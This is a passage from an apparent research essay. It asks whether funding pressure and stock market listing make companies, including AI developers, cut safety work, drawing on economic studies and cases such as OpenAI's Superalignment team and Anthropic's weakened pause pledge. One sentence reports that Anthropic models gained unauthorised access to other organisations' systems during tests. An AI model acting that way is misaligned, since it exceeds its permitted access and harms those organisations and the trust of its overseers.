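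*Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) studied 74,670 projects in the American natural gas industry. The industry is a convenient test because no producer controls the price of gas, so a price change gives them all a new reason to drill more or less. Private producers responded less to price changes than listed ones did. They adjusted their cheaper drilling but tended to sell expensive opportunities to listed companies. An earlier draft, *Do Public Firms Invest Differently than Private Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2012), found the same difference after discoveries of shale gas, which is costly to extract.

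A patient owner is little help to a company that can't pay for the project. Another explanation, from Asker and his colleagues, is that gas producers' share prices react less than most to earnings news, so their managers gain little by cutting investment. Both explanations could be right. But investors can value a gas well much more easily than a research programme, so listed gas producers may face less pressure than a listed AI developer would.

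### Listings that fell through

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that completed a listing with companies that applied to list and then withdrew. Companies that withdraw may have worse prospects, so the paper uses changes in the Nasdaq stock index while banks were collecting orders for the shares. A fall in the index during those weeks makes a company more likely to withdraw, but should have little effect on the quality of the company's inventions several years later. This method is closer to an experiment than matching companies by size.

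After listing, companies obtained about as many patents as before, but later inventors cited the new patents less often. The abstract of an early version of the study, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Does going public affect innovation?* (2011), put the decline in novelty at 50 percent. Many of the most skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from other, mostly private, companies.

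Bernstein (2012), in *IPOs and Innovation*, cautions that society may not lose from these changes. Inventors who leave may start new companies, and the prospect of a listing may encourage people to found companies. Wies and Moorman (2015), in *Going Public*, found a similar pattern in product launches. After listing, companies introduced more innovations but fewer breakthroughs.

Patents are a poor measure of safety research, much of which companies publish freely or keep to themselves. Staff departures are more relevant, because a safety team that loses its most experienced people may get worse even if its budget grows.

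### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as investment. Suppose two medical device makers each have $100 million in total assets. The private one owns a factory, so $60 million of its assets are physical, and it spends $7 million a year on equipment and $2 million on research. The listed one pays another company to make its devices, so only $10 million of its assets are physical, and it spends $3 million a year on equipment and $8 million on research.

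| Annual investment | Private company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, as a share of total assets | 7% | 3% |
| Equipment and research, as a share of total assets | 9% | 11% |
| Equipment and research, as a share of physical assets | 15% | 110% |

The top row resembles the main measure in the study by Asker and his colleagues, and the bottom row resembles the one in the tax study. Neither company is necessarily more patient.

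The reason for listing matters too. Spending fell at the 90 companies whose owners were only selling their own shares. The tax study, which found a shift towards research, also included companies that listed to raise money. So a change of owners may make managers more cautious about long-term spending, while new money allows them to do more of it.

Differences in size also make the comparison difficult. Before matching, the average private company in the database had $13.5 million of assets and the average listed company had $2.9 billion. The economists could therefore compare only large private companies with small listed ones, and 71 percent of the listed companies they matched came from the smallest tenth of the stock market. Among all listed companies, they found the same weak response to sales growth in every size group except the largest tenth, which responded more strongly than the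 private companies. The tax study leaves out companies with more than $1 billion of assets, so it can't show whether the largest companies are different.

### Executives about to sell and shareholders in a hurry

Other researchers compare listed companies with each other. Executives usually receive shares that they can't sell until the shares vest, several years later. Asker and colleagues cite a study by Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen that found companies cut spending on equipment, research and advertising when executives' shares were about to vest. Boards usually fix vesting dates years ahead, so a sudden change in a company's prospects is unlikely to explain both the vesting and the cuts.

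Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner studied companies that responded to a change in accounting rules by letting executives exercise their share options early. Investment fell at those companies too. The two studies support the part of Stein's model in which managers cut investment more when they plan to sell more shares. They also suggest that boards could reduce the problem without keeping their companies private, by making executives wait longer before selling.

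Some shareholders are more patient than others. In a 1998 study, Brian Bushee found that companies were less likely to cut research to improve their earnings when institutions, such as pension funds, owned a large part of them. But the opposite was true when those institutions traded frequently. Asker and his colleagues also found that companies with more short-term institutional shareholders adjusted their investment less in response to sales growth, although the statistical evidence was borderline. Funds looking for quick profits may also choose companies that are already run for the short term.

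In another study that Asker and his colleagues describe, companies that cut discretionary spending and narrowly beat analysts' forecasts avoided an immediate fall in their share price but performed worse in the long run. For safety work, the main worry is the delay between the cut and the damage, because executives may have sold their shares before the damage appears.

### Reporting every three months

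Reporting less often might help if quarterly results make managers short-sighted. American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017) compared companies that had to report more often with companies whose reporting did not change. Companies that reported more often cut their annual investment by 1.5 to 1.9 percent of total assets, depending on the measure, which was roughly a fifth of the 9 percent or so they had been investing. Their sales growth and efficiency later declined, which suggests they had given up worthwhile projects rather than wasteful ones.

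*Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a letter from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation opposing less frequent reports, argues that Kraft and his colleagues attributed the cuts to closer monitoring by investors. But they concluded that short-sighted management was the better explanation. The committee has stronger evidence from Britain, which stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014. Suhas Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found that companies that stopped publishing them did not significantly increase their investment or research spending.

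The British result doesn't necessarily contradict the American one. Companies may keep the habits they formed when reports were added, even after the reports end, and analysts can keep asking for quarterly figures. British companies could also choose whether to stop, so those that did may have differed from the rest. The American evidence is more than 50 years old, and investors now get information about companies from many other sources.

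In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting listed companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, in addition to their annual report. President Trump had called for an end to mandatory quarterly reporting. According to American Legal Blogger's *SEC proposes optional semi annual reporting regime* (2026), companies would choose once a year by ticking a box on their annual report, and a company applying to list could tick a similar box on its registration statement.

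FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investing, supports the plan because it believes the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and attracts short-term investors. Corporate commenters generally favour it too, but LexBlog's *Commenting on the comment letters* (2026) found only one company, the drug maker Eli Lilly, that had said it would switch.

The public response was much more hostile. Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the plan, counts more than 200,000 comments, 99 percent of them opposed, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). The public file from the SEC's 2018 request for views on the subject holds only 89 letters, according to Zach's *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting 2018 Comment Letter Tracker* (2026). A count inflated by a campaign is weak evidence of how reporting affects investment, but it shows that the SEC faces unusual opposition.

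The plan was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), in which four Wharton professors argue that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports* notes that such rules usually take 18 months to two years, although the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had promised to move faster. Anthropic therefore still has to report every quarter. Even under the new rule, it might choose to publish quarterly sales and profits because investors wanted them.

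Opponents of the plan also point to investment in AI. The committee cites an estimate that large technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026 while reporting quarterly. This is good evidence that quarterly reports don't prevent huge long-term projects when shareholders expect them to be profitable. It is much weaker evidence about safety tests, which investors usually can't see.

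### A trillion-dollar company with founders in control

Anthropic is far larger than the listed companies for which the evidence of underinvestment is strongest, and it listed mainly to raise money for itself, not for its existing shareholders. In both respects it resembles the companies that invest heavily more than those that cut back, at least while the money lasts.

The private companies in these studies are also poor models for a private AI developer. In a Federal Reserve survey that Asker and his colleagues cite, 94 percent of larger private companies had fewer than ten shareholders, and the controlling shareholder managed 83 percent of them. OpenAI has outside investors and needs to raise money repeatedly, so its managers may care as much about the price of the next funding round as a listed company's managers do about the share price. Evidence that owner-managed companies are patient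 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would become less patient if it listed.

Anthropic's founders may keep some of the freedom that an owner-manager has. They hold a majority of the general vote, whereas the median chief executive of a listed company in the matching study owned 0.66 percent of its shares. Outside shareholders can't easily vote the founders out or force a sale to another company. But founders with secure jobs can still care about the price they and their employees get for their shares. None of these studies separates founder-controlled companies from the rest, so it is unclear how much difference voting control makes.

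Anthropic's first quarterly results as a listed company will give a rough idea of the pressure it faces. If its profit falls well short of forecasts and the share price hardly moves, managers will have little reason to cut safety spending to please investors. A sharp drop in the price will give them a much stronger incentive to do so, as in Stein's model.

Bernstein's finding about departing inventors may apply to Anthropic more directly, because the founders can't use their votes to make employees stay. As restrictions on selling shares end, many of Anthropic's staff will be able to afford to leave. The company could replace them or buy a start-up that builds safety tools, much as the companies Bernstein studied did, but newcomers would need time to learn how Anthropic's models behave. A higher departure rate among safety researchers than among other researchers after the restrictions ended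 would be a warning sign, regardless of what happened to the budget.

### Whether safety work is research or maintenance

Some safety work, such as studying why a model deceives its users, is much like ordinary research in that it may take years to produce anything useful and may fail. Under American accounting rules, companies generally record research as a cost immediately but spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. Cutting $100 million of safety research therefore adds $100 million to this year's profit before tax, while cutting $100 million of servers that last four years adds only about $25 million.

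That tempts managers to cut research when they need to meet a forecast. But the tax study suggests that companies devote more of their investment to research after listing. The increase might not reach safety teams. If a developer raised its research budget from $10 billion to $14 billion but cut safety's share from 6 percent to 4 percent, its safety budget would fall from $600 million to $560 million. By the tax study's measure, the company would still appear more committed to the long term.

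Other safety work is more like maintenance. Staff watch for misuse of models already on sale, repair safeguards that users have learned to evade and protect the models from theft. A company can often postpone this work for a quarter without any visible harm. In the survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, most executives said they would cut discretionary spending, including maintenance, to meet an earnings target. The studies of listed and private companies mostly do not capture maintenance spending, because accounts mix it with other running costs.

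Delaying a model's release fits neither category. The accounts show lower sales but not what the company gained by waiting. If Anthropic postponed a release by six weeks, the usual measures of investment would show no increase in long-term spending and might show a decrease.

A stock market listing could affect safety tests that protect only people outside the company, even if it has no effect on investment. Records of injuries and pollution are a closer comparison for these tests than investment data.

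## Whether financial pressure makes companies less safe: evidence from other industries

Most American workplaces with more than ten employees must keep a log of injuries and show it to inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Economists can match these logs to companies' accounts to see whether workers get hurt more often when money is short or investors are demanding. Similar records exist for airlines and polluters, and much of the harm these companies do falls on people outside them.

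### Companies that only just meet their forecasts

eBay's share price fell 22 percent after the company missed analysts' earnings forecast by a single cent for the fourth quarter of 2004. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel give this example in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) to explain why managers work so hard to avoid a miss. They suspected that employees sometimes pay for it with their health.

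*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met an earnings forecast or beat it by up to two cents a share with companies that missed it or beat it by more. Earlier research had found that companies in the first group often adjust their spending or accounts to reach the target. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, the data covered 35,350 annual workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011.

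The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees if its parent company had only just met the earnings forecast, and 3.69 otherwise. After adjusting for other differences between the companies, the gap was 5 to 15 percent, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

Caskey and Ozel found signs of two causes, heavier workloads and lower spending. Employees produced more at companies that just met their forecasts, and a 10 percent increase in output per employee went with about 1 percent more injuries. Working faster may lead people to skip precautions, and working longer leaves them less time to rest. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers looked at discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Injuries were higher at companies that had cut this spending by an unusual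 amount. In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, most finance executives had said they would cut discretionary spending to meet a target.

This evidence doesn't prove that forecasts cause injuries. A rush of orders could exhaust workers and lead to injuries, while also raising profits just enough to meet the forecast. But a rush would often raise profits well above the forecast, and companies that comfortably beat theirs had fewer injuries. It's also possible that managers who neglect safety are good at persuading analysts to set forecasts they can meet.

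The link between financial pressure and injuries was weaker where injuries cost a company more. Unions negotiate over safety, insurers charge more after accidents, and companies with poor safety records can lose government contracts. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6 percent lower where unions were strong and 4.8 percent lower in states with expensive workers' compensation insurance. This suggests managers had some choice about how many people were injured.

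Other researchers have since used the same comparison to study harm to outsiders. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Thomas, Yao and colleagues (2022) found American companies released 15 percent more toxic material when their earnings were close to the forecast. People who live downwind of a factory can't demand higher wages for the risk, so this result is closer to the AI problem than the injury figures are.

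### What analysts notice

Analysts create the forecasts that put pressure on companies, but they also watch companies closely. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2018) used the same OSHA records to test which effect was stronger, and found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts. Moving from the bottom quarter of companies by analyst coverage to the top quarter was associated with 1.27 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers, or 16.4 percent of the average injury rate.

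Analysts may prefer to follow well-run companies. To check this, the researchers examined companies that lost analysts because a brokerage firm had closed or merged, which had nothing to do with conditions in their factories. Injury rates at those companies rose to 33.2 percent above the rates at similar companies. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is hard to believe. Companies usually lose only one or two analysts this way, yet the effect is twice as large as the difference in injury rates between companies with few analysts and companies with many.

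Accidents cost shareholders money, so analysts can have this effect even if they don't care about workers. Companies followed by more analysts were more likely to tie their chief executive's pay to safety, and they discussed safety more often when presenting their results. *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Zhang, 2025) similarly finds more injuries at companies whose shareholders were distracted.

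Both findings can be true. Suppose a factory has 7.7 injuries a year per 100 workers, roughly the average in the analyst study, and wider analyst coverage lowers this to 6.5. In a year when the company struggles to meet its forecast, pressure adds 12 percent and the rate rises to 7.3. The pressure causes more injuries, but the factory is still safer than it would be without the wider coverage. Bradley and colleagues found that coverage was associated with fewer injuries even after they controlled for companies' efforts to meet forecasts.

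### Debt, spare cash and the rush to produce

A company faces a financing constraint when it can't fund worthwhile spending because outside money is scarce or expensive. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) tested whether such companies have more accidents, using data on listed American companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6 percent higher, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5 percent higher. Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries, but debt in the same year or later did not, so the accidents probably weren't causing the borrowing.

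The effect of cash was harder to study. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers followed the same workplaces over time. They therefore turned to three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a 2004 tax holiday for profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. In all three cases, more cash flow led to fewer injuries. An increase of one standard deviation reduced injuries by an estimated 8.4 to 11.9 percent, and the effect was strongest at companies with a lot of debt. Each test has weaknesses, but the same error is unlikely to have affected all three.

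Malcolm Wardlaw explained to Insurance Journal (2016) that accidents are expensive in the long run, but "on a quarter-to-quarter basis, those debts have to be paid". An AI developer with a fixed lease is in much the same position when a safety test goes badly. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also reports that workplaces became less safe after companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders gained more control over them. Lenders pressed for lower costs and had no particular reason to exempt safety.

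On the other hand, Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations, which fits Michael Jensen's view that debt makes managers run a company more efficiently. Their sample was small, though, and a company can cut training or maintenance in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

Having money also doesn't guarantee safety. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and investigators partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve because of pressure to cut costs. BP was making billions of dollars a year at the time and could easily have paid for a new valve.

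Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines to separate the effect of having money from the effect of having more to gain by hurrying. When world metal prices rise, a mine has more cash to spend on safety, but every hour it stops work for repairs also costs it more in lost sales. Injuries and safety violations increased when metal prices rose. When a mine received more cash without a change in metal prices, injuries fell.

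Of these studies, this one bears most directly on the dispute over whether investors' money gives companies time for safety or speeds up the race. Both effects were real, but the rush to produce was stronger in a boom. AI developers also tend to receive the most money when a new model would be most valuable, which is when delay costs them most. Money would be more likely to improve safety if it arrived for reasons unrelated to the value of a new model, or if developers could spend it only on safety.

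### Airline profits and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, it had 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. The pattern was at least as strong when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so it doesn't just reflect well-managed airlines being both more profitable and safer.

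The effect seemed strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. The largest airlines may have had easier access to money, or regulators may have watched them more closely. Anthropic also has relatively easy access to money, but regulators have had much less experience inspecting AI developers than airlines.

Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker explain in *Flying safe* that later results are mixed. Their own study of airlines in seventy countries found better safety records where laws were stricter and governments enforced them well.

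Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) thinks the results conflict because researchers were looking for a linear relationship between profitability and safety. He studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit goal. According to BYU, an accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent an airline's results were above or below its goal. This closely resembles Caskey and Ozel's finding about forecasts. But Rose would expect airlines with heavy losses to be the most dangerous, while Madsen would expect them to be relatively safe.

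Madsen wasn't limited to publicly traded airlines, because private ones also have to publish their results. A financial target can apparently make a company less safe even if its shares aren't publicly traded. A private AI developer that has promised investors a certain revenue could feel similar pressure as the deadline approaches.

### Whether listed companies injure more people

*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022), by Claire Liang of Georgetown University and her co-authors, found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. The paper attributes the difference to outside attention. Newspapers wrote more about safety problems at listed companies, and regulators inspected those companies more often outside the normal schedule and fined them more heavily. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. In an interview for Georgetown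 McDonough's *Office Hours*, Liang also said listed companies are better funded.

Research on coal mines reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) followed mines that came under the ownership of listed companies, through a sale or a listing. It compared each mine before and after the change, so the mine's geology and equipment can't explain the difference. Output per hour rose by 13.2 percent, and deaths increased fourfold relative to the sample average. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57 percent, but the study found no increase in the most obviously dangerous ones.

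The whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling. When prices fall, shareholders can't easily tell whether low profits are the managers' fault, so managers have a strong reason to raise output and take risks that will probably go unnoticed. This is close to Stein's model, in which investors see only total profit. Listed companies also committed more violations after a regulator's office moved further away, while private ones did not. However, the sample included only 68 owners that were ever listed, and they may have bought mines they already planned to run harder.

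The two studies may have different results because they measure different outcomes. Reporters and inspectors can see frequent, ordinary injuries, so a listed company has good reason to prevent them. Nobody notices a small increase in the chance of a disaster until the disaster happens. If that explains the difference, going public could make an AI developer more careful about the failures its users see every day and less careful about the ones that worry safety researchers most.

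### Who owns the polluters

Greenhouse gases harm almost everyone, but the company that emits them bears very little of that harm. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compares American companies' emissions from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies emitted about a third of a standard deviation less than similar listed ones. They also received fewer penalties from the environmental regulator, although this result was weaker in closely matched comparisons.

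Private companies owned by private equity funds polluted about as much as listed ones. OpenAI, with its outside investors, is more like those companies than the independent ones, which included customer-owned electricity cooperatives. Staying off the stock market may do little to protect outsiders if a company's private owners want the same things as public shareholders.

Among listed companies, emissions were higher where share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news, which fits the theory that pressure for short-term profits leads companies to emit more. But emissions were lower where mutual funds owned more of the shares, so some investors may have helped reduce them.

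*Firm Ownership and Pollution* suggests why small shareholders might support spending to reduce pollution. Suppose a filter costs a company $10 million and spares each of a town's million residents $20 of harm. A resident who owns the whole company would lose $10 million to gain $20. A resident who owns a millionth of it would lose only $10 for the same gain, and should vote for the filter. In practice, small shareholders rarely get to vote on such things, and Shive and Forster describe an opposing theory in which people with tiny stakes don't feel responsible for what a company does. Small shareholders would have little say at Anthropic, where the founders hold most of the general vote.

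### After a private equity buyout

In a buyout, a private equity fund purchases a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and tries to sell it at a profit several years later. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) found that injuries fell by 11.1 to 15.0 percent after buyouts of 244 listed American companies, although critics expect such owners to squeeze the workforce. The decline began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. OSHA inspectors also found fewer violations on surprise visits, so the companies weren't merely hiding injuries.

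The fall was smaller where the buyout involved more debt, which fits the earlier evidence on borrowing. It was larger at companies that many analysts had followed and at those whose big shareholders traded often. Perhaps these companies had been under the most pressure to produce quick profits, though Cohn and colleagues call that explanation speculative. And if analysts make companies safer, as Bradley and colleagues found, losing them should have made these companies less safe. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information about operations, sometimes including safety, which alone could explain the improvement.

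The owners also stood to gain, because companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell. But neither this incentive nor the average result protects workers at every company. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project (2022), which campaigns on the industry's conduct, reported that OSHA had investigated at least four amputations and three deaths at the cleaning company PSSI since Blackstone bought it in 2018. That record is shocking, but without a comparison it can't show whether private equity made the company more dangerous.

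### The findings side by side

The percentages in the table come from different methods and measure different things, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean a stronger effect.

| Kind of pressure or owner | Companies studied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings only just meet the forecast | 868 listed US companies | 5–15% more injuries |
| Earnings close to the forecast | US companies | 15% more toxic releases |
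| Profit close to the company's goal | 133 US airlines | Accidents most likely |
| Many analysts instead of few | Listed US companies | 16.4% fewer injuries |
| Debt higher by one standard deviation | Listed US companies | 5.6% more injuries |
| Cash flow higher by one standard deviation | Listed US companies | 8.4–11.9% fewer injuries |
| Profit margin higher by one standard deviation | 35 US airlines | 7.4% fewer accidents |
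| Metal prices rise | US metal mines | More injuries |
| Cash rises but metal prices don't | US metal mines | Fewer injuries |
| Listed instead of private | Comparable US companies | Fewer injuries |
| Mine gets a listed owner | US coal mines | 57% more low-probability violations, more deaths |
| Independent private owner instead of a listing | US greenhouse gas emitters | Lower emissions |
| Private equity buys a listed company | 244 US companies | 11.1–15.0% fewer injuries |

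The evidence on debt and cash is the most consistent. A shortage of money generally makes companies less safe, although rising prices can outweigh the benefit of having more money. The effect of a stock market listing varies, depending on whether outsiders can see the danger and what managers gain by hurrying.

### From injured workers to harmed outsiders

American employers reported 2.5 million nonfatal injuries in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Injuries Plunge After Enforcement, Culture Shift* (2026). With that many cases, economists can detect a difference of 5 percent, but they can't do this for rare disasters. Even Rose's thirty years of airline records contained only about 120 fatal accidents, too few for precise estimates.

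A severe AI accident would be even rarer. Suppose each of five developers has a 1 percent chance of causing one in any year, and financial pressure raises that chance by 12 percent, to 1.12 percent. The probability of at least one accident within ten years rises from about 40 percent to 43 percent. The increase could mean many more deaths, but nobody could detect it by counting accidents. A developer that cut its tests could also go years without any sign that this was a mistake.

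Airlines get around this problem partly by studying near misses. For every million flights in the 1980s, the airlines in Rose's data reported 87 hazardous incidents and had only three accidents. AI developers also have near misses, such as when four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. If every developer counted such events in the same way, researchers could compare the numbers before and after a funding round or a listing. They would have to interpret the numbers carefully, because a conscientious company may report more of its incidents than a careless one. Rose found that large airlines reported more incidents when their profits were higher.

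The other big difference is who gets hurt. Injured workers are expensive for their employer, which may have to train replacements, pay higher wages or defend lawsuits. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company was worth 6.1 percent less for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate. Companies under financial pressure cut safety despite these costs. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital in another country, the developer may pay much less of the cost, so it has less reason to resist the same pressure. In Caskey and Ozel's data, unions and insurers weakened the effect of pressure on worker safety, but there is no obvious equivalent to protect the hospital's patients.

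A large enough AI disaster would harm the developer's own founders, staff and shareholders, which could make them more careful. In the coal study, private companies ran safer mines than listed companies only near their own headquarters, so owners seem to protect people they live among. But someone who bears a tiny part of the harm and receives a large part of the profit still has a reason to take too much risk.

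How a company pays its managers may also affect how much harm it causes that outsiders can't easily trace. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and externalities*, argue that owners who find it costly to monitor managers reward them for results instead, which encourages profitable practices that harm other people. Frontier developers pay their staff largely in shares, and few of their shareholders could judge a safety test.

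Publishing more safety information might make companies safer. After the financial crisis, Congress required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues found in 2017 that those mines became safer, although the regulator already published much of the same information. A similar rule could require listed AI developers to report their safety spending and near misses every quarter. It would probably slow them down somewhat, since the mines also produced less coal per worker.

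## What happened to AI safety work as funding rose and fell

AI developers, unlike American mine owners, don't have to include their safety records in their financial reports. Outsiders learn about developers' safety work mostly from layoffs, public promises, resignations and independent grades.

### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies shed several hundred thousand jobs in 2022 and 2023, after interest rates rose and the pandemic boom in online business ended. Some of the largest companies also cut teams that studied how their products could harm people.

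| Company | Cuts across the company | Cuts to ethics and safety teams | Company's explanation for the layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | About half of 7,500 staff, November 2022 | About 15% of trust and safety staff and almost all of its AI ethics team | It was losing more than $4 million a day |
| Meta | 11,000 jobs (13%), November 2022, and about 10,000 more in 2023 | A responsible innovation team of about two dozen, September 2022 | It had hired too many people during the pandemic |
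| Microsoft | 10,000 jobs (just under 5%), from January 2023 | An ethics and society team, from 30 people at its peak to seven in October 2022 and none in March 2023 | Customers were spending more cautiously |

Twitter had the least money to spare. Elon Musk had just bought it, partly with about $13 billion in loans that cost more than $1 billion a year in interest. The first layoffs largely spared the trust and safety staff, who enforce the site's rules on abuse and misinformation. But by May 2023 the company had cut its safety engineers from 279 to 55, according to figures it later gave Australia's online safety regulator. That 80 percent cut was about the same as for the company as a whole, while the trust and safety workforce, including contractors, fell by only 30 percent. Twitter mostly kept the people who handled daily complaints and lost those who built better tools, whose absence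 takes longer to notice. Musk also wanted looser rules on speech, so he might have made some of these cuts even if Twitter had been profitable.

Microsoft could easily have afforded to keep the team of seven ethicists that worked most closely with its product designers, but it broke the team up because it was in a hurry. It made a profit of about $72 billion that financial year and agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in the same month that it announced the layoffs. In October 2022, an executive told the ethics team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands "at a very high speed", according to a recording leaked to the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft had not abandoned the subject, since it still had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in May 2023, a little over a third of them full-time.

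Meta's case is harder to interpret. It dissolved its team two months before the first mass layoffs and said most of the members would do similar work elsewhere in the company. Its share price fell by about 64 percent in 2022, and shareholders complained about its spending. Despite that pressure, Meta kept funding virtual reality, a long-term project that mattered a great deal to its founder, and lost nearly $14 billion on it that year. The team it dissolved was cheap and had no powerful defender.

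These teams mostly worked on bias, harassment and misinformation rather than on catastrophic risks, and none of the three companies depended on venture funding. Frontier start-ups could still raise money. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic, then went bankrupt in November. Anthropic kept the money, and FTX's administrators later sold the stake to other investors. FTX's charitable fund had promised more than $130 million in its first few months, partly for AI safety, and its staff warned when they resigned that it might not pay many of its grants. In that downturn, independent researchers waiting for grants were more exposed than the safety team of a start-up that already had its investors' money.

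### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. OpenAI was not short of money, since Microsoft had agreed to a large investment six months earlier.

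The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured, and OpenAI's business was growing quickly. The table shows how much computing power the team would have received under two readings of the promise, assuming the company had 100 units in 2023 and tripled that amount every year.

| Year | Total computing power | Share if the team gets 20 units every year | Share if 20 units in total have to last four years |
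|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The team seems not to have received even that. People familiar with its work told reporters in May 2024 that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never received close to 20 percent. That month its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he criticised the company for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups.

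Neither side blamed a shortage of cash. The team was competing for chips with product teams inside a well-funded company, much like the departments in Kornai's factories. Investors' money could have protected the team only if someone could have made OpenAI keep its promise. A contract could have set aside a fixed number of chip-hours each month and let an outside auditor check that the team received them.

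Investors' money helped some of the researchers after they left. Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar work, and Sutskever raised money for Safe Superintelligence. A company can lose its safety team without the field losing those researchers, if someone else will pay them. The two resignations began a long series at OpenAI, according to the technology newsletter Memorandum, though the later departures had various causes. For example, one economics researcher was uncomfortable with the direction of his team's work.

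### Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, committed it to pausing development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 the company raised $30 billion, and less than two weeks later it published a third version of the policy without that unconditional promise. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while its competitors raced ahead.

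Competition was therefore the stated reason, and a lack of money can't have been the real one. Anthropic's leaders were also influenced by their belief that pausing alone would leave the most powerful systems to less careful companies, a concern that a bigger cash reserve doesn't address.

Other developers did much the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies that needed large sums from investors, while Google DeepMind and Meta could rely on advertising profits and already answered to the stock market. Because companies with such different finances moved in the same direction within a few years, a shared pressure explains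 the change better than how any one of them raises money. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

A weaker pledge does not necessarily mean less safety work. The reviewers still gave Anthropic the highest grade and credited its policy's commitments to outside audits, though they urged it to restore the promise to pause. In November, after its listing, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Money may have made that delay easier to bear, but the weaker pledge gives Anthropic more freedom to decide against the next one.

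### A resignation and a broken alliance

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, because researchers who could see the dangers carried on, believing a competitor would otherwise move faster.

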